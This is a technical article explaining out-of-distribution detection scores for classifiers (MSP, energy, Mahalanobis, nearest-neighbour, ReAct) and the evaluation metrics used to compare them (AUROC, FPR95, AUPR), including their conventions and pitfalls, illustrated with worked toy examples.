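# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for image and text classifiers

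## The task and the scores that are compared

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. For example, a food classifier should reject selfies instead of labelling them as a dish (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). Most methods leave the classifier unchanged and use it to compute a single number for each input, called the score, which should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. A benchmark mixes data from the classifier's own classes with data from other classes and measures how well a score separates the two.

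The usual starting point is a simple score that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Zhang, Yang and colleagues later gathered 40 methods into one test platform in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). About half of these are post-hoc scores, which anyone can compute from a trained classifier without retraining it. Most of the others change how the classifier is trained. Post-hoc scores are the main subject here.

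### A classifier that cannot decline

A classifier with n classes turns an input x into n raw numbers, one per class. These are the logits, f₁(x) to fₙ(x). The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

pⱼ(x) = exp fⱼ(x) / (exp f₁(x) + … + exp fₙ(x))

The probabilities add up to one whatever the input is, and the formula has no option for "none of these". A network trained to recognise cats, dogs and horses will therefore divide all of its probability among those three classes even when the image shows a kettle. This design assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

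A classifier often favors one class even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top-class probability averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

To reject an input is to withhold the label and do something else, such as passing the case to a person or switching to a cautious default. The decision follows a fixed rule:

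accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, and reject it otherwise

Here S is the score and λ is the threshold. Papers differ on whether a high S means more or less OOD. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use a high score to mean "more OOD". All scores below follow the opposite convention, so a higher score means a more familiar input.

Choosing the threshold λ requires no unfamiliar data. A practitioner scores a held-out batch of in-distribution (ID) inputs, which belong to the known classes, and sets λ so that most of them pass, typically 95%. With 10,000 such inputs, the threshold falls just above the 500 lowest scores. The practitioner therefore knows in advance roughly how many ID inputs the system will reject. Only testing can show how many unfamiliar inputs it will accept, because that depends on both the score and those inputs.

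### What counts as out of distribution

New data can differ from training data in two ways that matter here. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the labels still apply, as with a blurred photograph or a cartoon of a dog. In a semantic shift, the class itself is new, as with a kettle when no training class covers kettles. Yang and colleagues describe detecting semantic shift as the mainstream form of the task. Under that definition, a good system rejects the kettle but still labels the blurred dog. Zhang and colleagues call detection "full-spectrum" when the test includes both kinds of shift and the blurred dog counts as in-distribution (ID).

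Zhang and colleagues also noticed that earlier papers, including theoretical ones, never formally state what makes a distribution OOD, so they define it. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for any share δ below one, some region of input-label pairs holds more than δ of its probability, while the ID distribution puts less probability on that region than any positive number ε. In effect, the two distributions do not overlap. A photograph of a car is OOD for a data set of animals, because the pair "this picture, labelled car" has zero density there. The definition is harder to apply to a photograph of a car with a dog in the passenger seat, and real test sets contain such pictures.

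They derive a formal goal from this definition, which is to minimise the open space risk, the fraction of the probability mass the detector accepts that is OOD. If this is the only goal, a detector can reach zero risk by accepting a handful of unmistakable dogs and rejecting everything else. In practice, researchers use measures that also count the ID inputs a detector wrongly rejects.

Older work often uses "out-of-distribution" more loosely. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and treated reviews of consumer products as OOD. The labels still apply to product reviews and only the subject has changed, so under the narrow definition this is a covariate shift (text researchers tend to call it background shift). Yang and colleagues leave some room for the broader meaning. In medical imaging, or where privacy is at stake, an operator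 may want the model to reject anything that departs from its training data, including blurred images of dogs. A score that does well under one meaning can do badly under the other, because rejecting a blurred dog is correct under the broader meaning but a mistake under the narrow one.

Researchers divide data with semantic shift into near-OOD data, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD data, which do not. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) give examples of both, using sets of small photographs, in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of everyday things, CIFAR-10 is near-OOD because its ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks, are of much the same sort. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN is far-OOD because its photographs of house numbers differ in both content and style.

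Researchers have no agreed measure of nearness. For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD data by what the pictures show. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, because with so many classes, few subjects are clearly distant from all of them. They instead sorted the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. That is a sensible way to grade difficulty, but it means that near-OOD is harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly because the sets were sorted that way.

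Several related fields have almost the same aim as OOD detection. In open-set recognition, a classifier must also label known classes correctly and flag unknown ones, and Yang and colleagues treat it as the same problem, tested differently. Open-set benchmarks usually split the classes of one data set, for example treating six of the ten handwritten digits as known and four as unknown, whereas OOD benchmarks keep one data set whole and take the unknown inputs from others. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data, which OOD researchers allow. Anomaly detection is less similar. It treats all normal inputs as one group, does not have to classify them, and is often used to find changes in appearance, such as a scratch on a manufactured product.

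### Scores computed from the logits

A score can be computed from a trained network's logits or from the feature vector h(x), which holds the activations of the layer just before them. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) groups 21 post-hoc scores by what they use: five use the logits alone, ten use the features, four alter activations or weights before computing a logit-based score, and two combine features with logits. Researchers disagree about whether any of these quantities indicates that an input belongs to the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do not.

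The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, the probability of the top class:

S(x) = max pⱼ(x)

A classifier's predicted probability can still be used for detection even though random noise can receive a value of 91%. The probability doesn't have to be accurate, as long as familiar inputs receive higher values than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they usually do, even when both groups receive high values.

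MSP ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. Entropy takes it into account, and with the sign turned so that higher means more familiar the score is

S(x) = p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ

The softmax outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 in natural units. The entropies differ because the first output puts all its probability on two classes, while the second spreads it over three. With only two classes, entropy and MSP always give the same ranking. With more classes the rankings can differ, though perhaps not often in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution. This equals log n minus the entropy, where n is the number of classes, so it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. Its results were highly correlated with those of MSP.

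A long list of classes causes trouble for both. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that ImageNet contains many classes that look alike. A clear photograph of a dog may fit two breeds equally well, and the network then splits its probability between them. The MSP falls to about one half, and a threshold may reject a perfectly ordinary dog because its exact breed is hard to settle. Their remedy is to skip the softmax and use the maximum logit:

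S(x) = max fⱼ(x)

If two breeds have logits of 8 each and a third class has 0, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is about 0.5, while the maximum logit is 8. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels to one image, since these have no single softmax distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that the score is mathematically new.

The energy score takes all the logits into account without normalising them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrow the idea from energy-based models, which give low energy to data like those seen in training and high energy to other data. They define the energy of an input as minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Its negative serves as the score:

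S(x) = log(exp f₁(x) + … + exp fₙ(x))

The original includes a temperature T that rescales the logits, and setting T = 1 gives this form. The expression behaves like a smoothed maximum. It is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log n.

A line of algebra connects MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score. The logarithm of the MSP is the largest logit minus the energy score. Rearranged:

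energy score = maximum logit − log MSP

Log MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. When the network is confident, log MSP is close to zero, so the energy score is close to the maximum logit. The same identity supports Liu and colleagues' argument against MSP. Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of what distinguishes these inputs.

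Three inputs to a three-class network show the consequences.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (8, 5, 4) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 8 | 8.07 |
| (8, 6, 4) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 8 | 8.14 |

The second row adds 4 to every logit in the first. Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so MSP and entropy are the same for both rows, while the maximum logit and the energy score rise by exactly 4. In the third row, the second-largest logit is closer to the largest. By MSP, (8, 6, 4) is less familiar than (4, 1, 0), but by energy it is far more familiar. A threshold of 0.9 on MSP would therefore accept the first input and reject the third, while a threshold of 6 on energy would do the reverse.

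Pairs like the first two rows occur with real pictures. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a house number for which a CIFAR-10 network gave top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. This one chosen pair illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how often it helps.

Liu and colleagues argue from the training loss that the overall level of the logits carries information about familiarity. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and since the largest logit dominates the energy score, this raises the score on training data overall. They also make the stronger claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. However, the usual classifier loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which do not change when the same constant is added to every logit of an input.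 Two networks could therefore have identical losses and predictions but rank inputs differently by energy. Training raises the level of the logits as a side effect but does not determine it, so whether the level separates ID from OOD inputs has to be tested empirically.

### Scores computed from the features

Feature-based scores measure how far h(x) lies from the features of the training data. The best known is the Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They run the training set through the finished network and compute the mean feature vector μⱼ of each class. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how features vary around their class means. The distance to class j is then

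MDⱼ(x) = (h(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μⱼ)

and the score is minus the smallest of these distances, S(x) = −min MDⱼ(x).

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because it uses the inverse covariance. Suppose two features vary independently, one with variance 4 and the other with variance 0.25. A displacement of 2 from the class mean adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance along the first feature and 2²/0.25 = 16 along the second, so a displacement counts for more in directions where the training data vary little. Sharing one covariance matrix Σ across classes also helps make it invertible. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and ResNet-18, a common network for it, has 512 features. With fewer images than features, a covariance matrix estimated from a single class would have no inverse.

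The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Lee and colleagues motivate this with a known result: if classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the features is exactly a softmax over weighted sums, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. They suggest that the features of a trained softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian too, though many other distributions lead to the same softmax. As evidence, they report that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, by this distance, was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax. However, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a formal test of normality on the features of each class, and the features failed it. The distance can still be useful when the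 features aren't Gaussian, but it is no longer guaranteed to measure density.

The name "Mahalanobis" also covers more than one procedure. Lee and colleagues refine the plain distance in two ways. They change each test image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, and they combine distances from several layers of the network using weights fitted on validation data. With a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of house-number images as OOD, and the version with both refinements detected 96.4%. Zhang and colleagues list the single-layer and multi-layer versions as separate methods. A reader comparing two papers' figures for "Mahalanobis" needs to know which version each one used.

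Ren and colleagues found that the plain distance works well on far-OOD data but often fails on near-OOD data, and *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports the same weakness. To find out why, Ren and colleagues split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. OOD images lay further out than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but the two groups looked alike in the rest. Because the distance adds up the contributions from every direction, the many uninformative ones hid the difference in those 120.

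Their fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set with the class labels ignored, call the distance to it MD₀, and define

S(x) = −min (MDⱼ(x) − MD₀(x))

In directions that do not distinguish the classes, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel and the score depends mainly on the directions that do. Up to constants, the score compares how probable the features are under the best-fitting class with how probable they are under the training data as a whole. Ren and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial data in which ID and OOD points differed in only one dimension. Plain distance reached an AUROC (the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD one) of 83%, and the relative version reached 100%. On the real CIFAR pair, the relative version raised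 AUROC from 75% to 81%.

When the same team fine-tuned large pre-trained networks on the ID classes, the distance worked about as well without the subtraction on most tasks. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. A later variant, Mahalanobis++, instead rescales every feature vector to unit length before fitting the Gaussians.

Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and measure distance to individual training examples. They scale each feature vector to length one, z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, store these vectors for the whole training set, and let r_k(x) be the distance from z(x) to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. The score is

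S(x) = −r_k(x)

An input counts as familiar if at least k training examples lie close to it in feature space, whatever shape the class forms there. When k is 1, a single odd training image can make a nearby test input look familiar, while values in the thousands start to make members of a small or spread-out class look unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

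Scaling to unit length discards the feature vector's size and keeps its direction, so the score in effect compares angles. Sun and colleagues report that without this scaling, nearest-neighbour distance in a standard classifier's features performs poorly, which may explain why such an obvious method was proposed so late. They also got better results from networks trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together in feature space. That variant is not purely post-hoc, because it requires a differently trained network.

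### Clipping activations and adding a virtual logit

Some methods change the features before computing an ordinary logit score. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) builds on an observation about a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average activation was roughly the same across features for ImageNet photographs, but it varied much more for OOD photographs of plants from iNaturalist, with a few features reaching very large positive values. Because each logit is a weighted sum of features, a few very large activations can produce a high logit and therefore a confident prediction.

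ReAct caps every feature at a constant c before the last layer:

h̄(x) = min(h(x), c), taken feature by feature

The last layer then computes new logits from h̄(x), and any logit-based score can be applied to them; Sun, Guo and Li use energy by default. As an invented example, suppose one class weights three features by (1, 1, 2). An OOD input with features (0.5, 0.8, 6) has a logit of 13.3, while an ID input with features (1.2, 0.9, 0.8) has a logit of 3.7. Clipping the features at c = 1 lowers the OOD logit to 3.3 and the ID logit only to 3.5, so the ID input now has the higher logit.

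Sun, Guo and Li set the clipping threshold c at the 90th percentile of activations on ID data, which leaves 90% of those activations unchanged and gave c = 1.00 for the ImageNet network. They chose this percentile using images of random noise as OOD data, so that the real test sets were not used for tuning. Clipping also discards some useful signal. Classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8% at this setting, and clipping at the 10th percentile made the classifier nearly useless. The system can avoid this loss by classifying accepted inputs from their original features, which requires only a second run of the last layer.

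Yang and colleagues report one explanation for the outsized activations. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages estimated from training data. Those averages don't fit OOD inputs, so some activations come out abnormally high. If this explanation is right, ReAct's effectiveness should depend on the architecture, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit in networks without batch normalisation.

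Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Zhang and colleagues credit to Wang and colleagues (2022), combines a feature score with a logit score. Zhang and colleagues summarise it as adding to the logits a term based on the size of a feature residual, which is the part of an input's feature vector that the pattern of the training features does not account for. The rationale is that each score misses information the other captures. Logits depend only on the directions in feature space that the last layer uses to tell classes apart, so an input can be very unusual in some other direction without changing them. A pure feature distance ignores which class has the highest logit and by how much.

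### Why one network and one pass

All of these scores come from a single trained network, which is a large part of their appeal. An obvious alternative is to train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and check whether they agree. An ensemble of five networks needs five rounds of training, five sets of stored weights and five forward passes (runs of an input through a network) for every decision. A single-model score needs only the forward pass that the classifier already makes to produce a label. As a compromise, some researchers train one network specially so that a single pass also yields a good estimate of uncertainty. Post-hoc scores don't need this special training, and Yang and colleagues remark that the cost of retraining can be prohibitive for a system already in production.

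The phrase "one forward pass" doesn't account for the computation that follows the pass. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet-sized pictures with a ResNet-50. MSP, maximum logit and ReAct added little to the network's ordinary running time, while the nearest-neighbour score was among those that could increase it by orders of magnitude. But in the nearest-neighbour paper, Sun and colleagues describe the score's speed as similar to that of the baselines and note that modern approximate search handles billions of images in milliseconds. Both reports can be true because the time depends heavily on the size of the stored set and on the search software.

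The scores differ even more in how much memory they need. Logit scores store nothing beyond the network. A Mahalanobis score for CIFAR-10 with 512 features stores ten mean vectors and one matrix, which take about a megabyte. The nearest-neighbour score stores a vector for each of the 50,000 training images, or about 100 megabytes. With a ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet training set, it needs about ten gigabytes, many times the size of the network. Stored vectors also carry information about the training examples, and Zhang and colleagues warn that methods that store them are open to privacy attacks.

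## How a score is judged: AUROC, FPR95 and their limits

A test of any of these scores yields two lists of numbers, one for the ID test inputs and one for the OOD test inputs. A measure condenses the two lists into a single figure. Ten invented inputs are enough to show how the common measures work:

| Group | Scores (higher = more familiar) |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 |

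No threshold separates these groups completely, because the OOD input at 0.95 scores higher than three of the ID inputs.

### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure for this task. If 99% of inputs are ID, a system that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects no OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of ID inputs the system accepts (the true positive rate) against the share of OOD inputs it accepts (the false positive rate).

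This area is the chance that a random ID input outscores a random OOD one, so we can compute it by counting pairs. The toy set has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The ID inputs at 0.99 and 0.97 outscore all five OOD inputs, those at 0.90 and 0.80 outscore four each, and the one at 0.60 outscores three. That makes 21 wins, so AUROC is 21/25 = 84%. Random scores give about 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which 80% to 90% is "good" and anything under 60% is a failure.

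FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.60. Two of the five OOD inputs, those scoring 0.95 and 0.70, are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 40%. Some papers report the complement, the share of OOD inputs rejected at that threshold. For example, Lee and colleagues report that plain Mahalanobis distance detected 54.5% of house numbers, which is an FPR95 of 45.5%.

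FPR95 is sensitive to the lowest-scoring ID inputs because they set the threshold. If the ID input at 0.60 had scored 0.35 instead, FPR95 would double from 40% to 80%, while AUROC would fall only from 84% to 76%.

The two measures can therefore rank scores differently. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on pictures of textures, Liu and colleagues report that the energy score has a better FPR95 than MSP (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%). The same reversal appears on house numbers. The measures can also rank the difficulty of test sets differently. Using the best of 21 scores for each figure, Rozumnyi and colleagues found AUROCs of 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 83.3% on another ImageNet test set, so the two look about equally hard. The FPR95s were 65.0% and 48.2%, which make Fi-ImageNet-1k look harder.

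FPR95 is more relevant to an operator whose threshold will accept 95% of ID inputs. AUROC suits comparisons made before anyone has picked a threshold, but it also gives weight to thresholds that would reject half of the ID inputs, which few operators would tolerate.

### Which group counts as positive

The 95% in FPR95 refers to the positive group, which is ID inputs in some papers and OOD inputs in others. If OOD inputs are the positives, the threshold has to catch 95% of them, and the false positives are the ID inputs that the system also rejects. To catch all five OOD inputs in the toy set, the system must reject every input scoring up to 0.95. This includes the ID inputs at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC stays at 84%, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

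Zhang and colleagues state that OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD images as the positives, and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent. That precedent only partly supports the convention, because Hendrycks and Gimpel treated ID images as the positives and switched the labelling for one of their two precision-recall figures. For FPR95, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, which introduced the NINCO test set for ImageNet classifiers, accept 95% of ID inputs, as do Rozumnyi and colleagues. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, *ProtoGCD* (2025) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) are recent papers that give the same definition.

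*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark that adopts OpenOOD's measures, mixes the two conventions. It names OOD as the positive class but describes FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data are correctly classified. By that definition, FPR95 would be 5% for every score, because the false positives would be the ID inputs rejected as OOD. The reported figure is presumably the share of OOD images accepted. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two versions without saying so.

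Released code doesn't settle the matter:

| Code | Positive group | FPR95 on the toy set |
|---|---|---|
| detectors | ID | 40% |
| pytorch-ood | OOD | 60% |
| *metric_utils.py* | whichever group the caller passes first | 40% or 60% |
| Torch-Uncertainty | an argument that the user sets | 40% or 60% |

The first, second and fourth of these are general-purpose Python libraries, while *metric_utils.py* accompanies VOS, a method that trains classifiers with synthetic outliers. A comment in that file describes the positive class as the outliers, but the code doesn't enforce this. The file also uses the threshold whose acceptance rate is nearest to 95%, whereas detectors and pytorch-ood use the first one that reaches 95%. With 16 positives, the nearest threshold would accept 15 and the first to reach 95% would accept all 16, but the difference vanishes with thousands of test images.

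The ID-positive version is more practical because its threshold can be set with ID data alone, whereas the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs depends on inputs the operator has not yet seen. The OOD-positive version is still useful because it measures what share of ID inputs a system must wrongly reject to catch nearly all OOD inputs. However, both versions have the same name, which can cause confusion. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) avoids this by including both groups in the label, as in FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means inputs with a semantic shift.

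### The mix of the test set

AUROC and FPR95 use proportions within each group, so they don't depend on the relative size of the groups, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. With ID as the positive group, recall is the share of ID inputs that the system accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID.

In the toy set, lowering the threshold from the top picks up the five ID inputs at precisions of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7. Their mean gives an AUPR of 85.3%. With OOD as the positive group, the same calculation from the bottom up gives 88.5%. The result also depends slightly on the software. *metric_utils.py* averages in steps, as above, while detectors and pytorch-ood join the points of the curve with straight lines, which lowers the 85.3% to 83.5%. On a large test set, the two methods give nearly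 the same value.

Detection error also combines the two groups. It is the lowest error rate that any threshold can reach:

detection error = smallest value of π × (share of ID rejected) + (1 − π) × (share of OOD accepted)

Here π is the assumed share of ID inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* fixes it at one half, while the detectors library sets it to the share of ID inputs in the test set. The toy set has equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, so both choices give 20%.

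If we replace each OOD input with ten copies of itself, there are 50 OOD inputs and still five ID inputs, but the scores are no better or worse than before.

| Measure | 5 ID, 5 OOD | 5 ID, 50 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| FPR95 (95% of ID accepted) | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AUPR, ID positive | 85.3% | 54.3% |
| AUPR, OOD positive | 88.5% | 98.4% |
| Detection error, weighted by the test mix | 20.0% | 5.5% |

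The 5.5% is misleadingly good, because the threshold that achieves it rejects three of the five ID inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* reports the harmonic mean of the two AUPRs as a balanced figure, but that doesn't remove the dependence either, since the mean falls from 87% to 70% in this example.

The effect is just as large in published results. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95% both for CIFAR-10 images against photographs of scenes and for film reviews against product reviews, but the AUPRs, with OOD as the positive class, are 97% and 60%. Random scores would get 67% on the first test and 11% on the second, because a random score's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test set. They print these chance levels next to their results, and an AUPR is hard to interpret without them.

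A reader can sometimes tell from the other figures that the groups were unequal in size. For MSP on textures, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 88.5% and an AUPR of 97.2%. With equal groups, a system that accepts a share r of the positives and a share F of the negatives has a precision of r/(r + F), which is F/(r + F) short of 1. This shortfall is at least F/2, because neither share can exceed 1. The average of F over all levels of recall is 1 minus the AUROC, or 11.5%, so the average shortfall would be at least 5.75 percentage points and the AUPR could be no higher than about 94%. The reported AUPR is therefore possible only if there were more positives than negatives.

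AUPR accounts for the base rate (the share of OOD inputs among all inputs), which is one argument for using it. But the base rate in a benchmark usually reflects how many images its creators happened to collect. Operators care about the base rate in use, which may be far lower.

Suppose that 1 input in 100 is OOD and that a detector has an FPR95 of 17%, about the best figure that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained on NINCO with a strong classifier. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector rejects 83 of the 100 OOD inputs in a set of 10,000. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495. Only 83 of its 578 rejections, or 14%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, 94% of its rejections would be correct.

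Most of this shortfall comes from the convention of accepting 95% of ID inputs, not from the score. At that acceptance rate, even a perfect score would reject 495 ID inputs along with all 100 OOD inputs, so only 17% of its rejections would be correct. For half of the rejections to be correct while the system still catches 83 OOD inputs, it could reject no more than 83 ID inputs, under 1% of them. FPR95 does not measure how many OOD inputs would be accepted at that stricter threshold. At the 95% threshold, filtering reduces the share of OOD inputs from 1% to about 0.2% (17 of the 9,422 accepted). Whether that reduction justifies 495 false alarms depends on how disruptive a rejection is.

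### Sampling error

FPR95 is a proportion measured on a finite set of images, so it carries a sampling error. Rozumnyi and colleagues work this out for *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, which has only 655 OOD images. Hold the threshold fixed, and let p be the probability that the system wrongly accepts a random OOD image from the population behind the test set. The measured FPR95 is the mean of n independent outcomes, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so

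variance of the measured FPR95 = p(1 − p)/n

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the standard error is at most 1/(2√n). For 655 images, this bound is 1.95 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points either way. A small test set makes the result noisier but does not bias it. In a check with 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger test sets, the results had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points, and their mean stayed within 0.13 points of the result on the full set.

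An error of two points is small compared with the gaps between test sets, which often exceed ten points, but not compared with the gaps between scores. For a ResNet-50 on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best score beat the second best by 2.1 points. Both scores were computed on the same images, so the error of the difference depends on how often their decisions differ. If they differ on a share d of the n images, the standard error of the difference is at most √(d/n). With d at 10%, that is 1.2 points, so the 2.1-point lead is less than two standard errors. The best score was also chosen from 21 using the same images, which favours scores that did well on them by chance.

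The FPR95 threshold also has sampling error. If a practitioner sets it on 500 held-out ID inputs, the share of future ID inputs it accepts will vary around 95% with a standard error of about one percentage point. With the 48,365 ID images that Rozumnyi and colleagues used, the standard error is about 0.1 points.

The formula covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which images end up in the test set. It doesn't account for the choice of OOD classes or for variation between training runs of the same network. The choice of classes may matter more than the number of images, since testing on a million images of the same classes would nearly eliminate sampling error but reveal little about performance on other classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a random sample from all the concepts a system might encounter, so they selected their classes by hand for variety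 and difficulty.

### What an average hides

Papers usually test on several OOD sets and report the mean, which depends on whether each set or each image gets equal weight. In OpenOOD v1.5, the near-OOD group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images, and NINCO, with 5,879. The lowest FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found was 33.1% on SSB-hard and 16.9% on NINCO. Weighting the two sets equally gives a mean of 25%, while weighting every image equally gives 31%, because SSB-hard supplies nine tenths of the images.

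The average FPR95 over several test sets equals the FPR95 on one set that mixes them in equal shares, provided the threshold comes from ID data. So every average implies some mix of unfamiliar inputs, even if nobody chose it deliberately. An operator whose cameras mostly fail by going dark faces a very different mix from one whose users upload pictures of animals the classifier has no class for.

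Bitterwolf and colleagues summarize FPR95 as the mean over NINCO's 64 classes, but they ask researchers to publish the per-class results too, since a low mean can hide failures on individual classes. A vision transformer (an image network built on the architecture behind language models) with the Mahalanobis score had the lowest mean of all the combinations they tried, but it accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers tend to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the pictures of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. A class has about 92 images on average, so the standard error of a per-class result can reach five points, though this hardly matters for a result of 98%.

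They also plot the distribution of FPR95 across OOD classes. For each value of FPR95, the curve shows the share of classes on which the detector scores that value or lower, and the area above the curve is the mean. Two detectors with similar means can have differently shaped curves. On the same vision transformer, the maximum logit had a clearly lower mean FPR95 than MSP, but most of the gain came from classes that were already easy. On the hardest classes, it did about as well as MSP.

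Bitterwolf and colleagues use a pass or fail instead of an average for inputs that any sensible detector should reject. They built 17 synthetic tests of 400 images each, such as plain black images, plain white images and noise, and count a test as failed when the system accepts more than 10% of its images. An average would hide some of the failures. With the ViM score, the vision transformer accepted 0.5% of images of one uniform colour but all of the white ones. MSP on the same network accepted none of either. A camera fault could easily produce a white image, so a detector that accepts white images could be a bad choice even if its average score on photographs is good.

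The 10% limit is a convention, and a detector whose true rate is near 10% may pass or fail by chance, since 400 images leave a standard error of 1.5 points. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) adopts the averaging by class and the count of failed tests. Its figures plot the mean over the synthetic tests instead of the count, because many detectors fail the same number of tests and their points would overlap. As a result, the figures don't show how many tests each detector fails.

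### Measures of the gap between the groups

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. A detector gets a perfect result whether it scores every ID input just above every OOD input or leaves a wide gap between them. A wide gap would be safer in use, because a slightly misplaced threshold would still separate the two groups. "Beyond AUROC and co." (Humblot-Renaux et al., 2023) proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which also takes the gap into account.

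To compute AUTC, the pytorch-ood code first rescales the scores so that the lowest in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then moves a threshold from 0 to 1, recording at each step the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted. AUTC is the mean of the areas under these two error curves, and lower is better.

This simplifies. The area under each curve is just an average of rescaled scores: the mean OOD score for one, and 1 minus the mean ID score for the other. Hence

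AUTC = ½ × (1 − (mean ID score − mean OOD score))

with both means taken after rescaling. In the toy set the raw means are 0.852 and 0.58 and the scores span 0.69, so the rescaled gap is 0.39 and AUTC is 30%. A value of 0 requires every ID input to sit at the top of the range and every OOD input at the bottom. If the two means are equal, AUTC is 50%.

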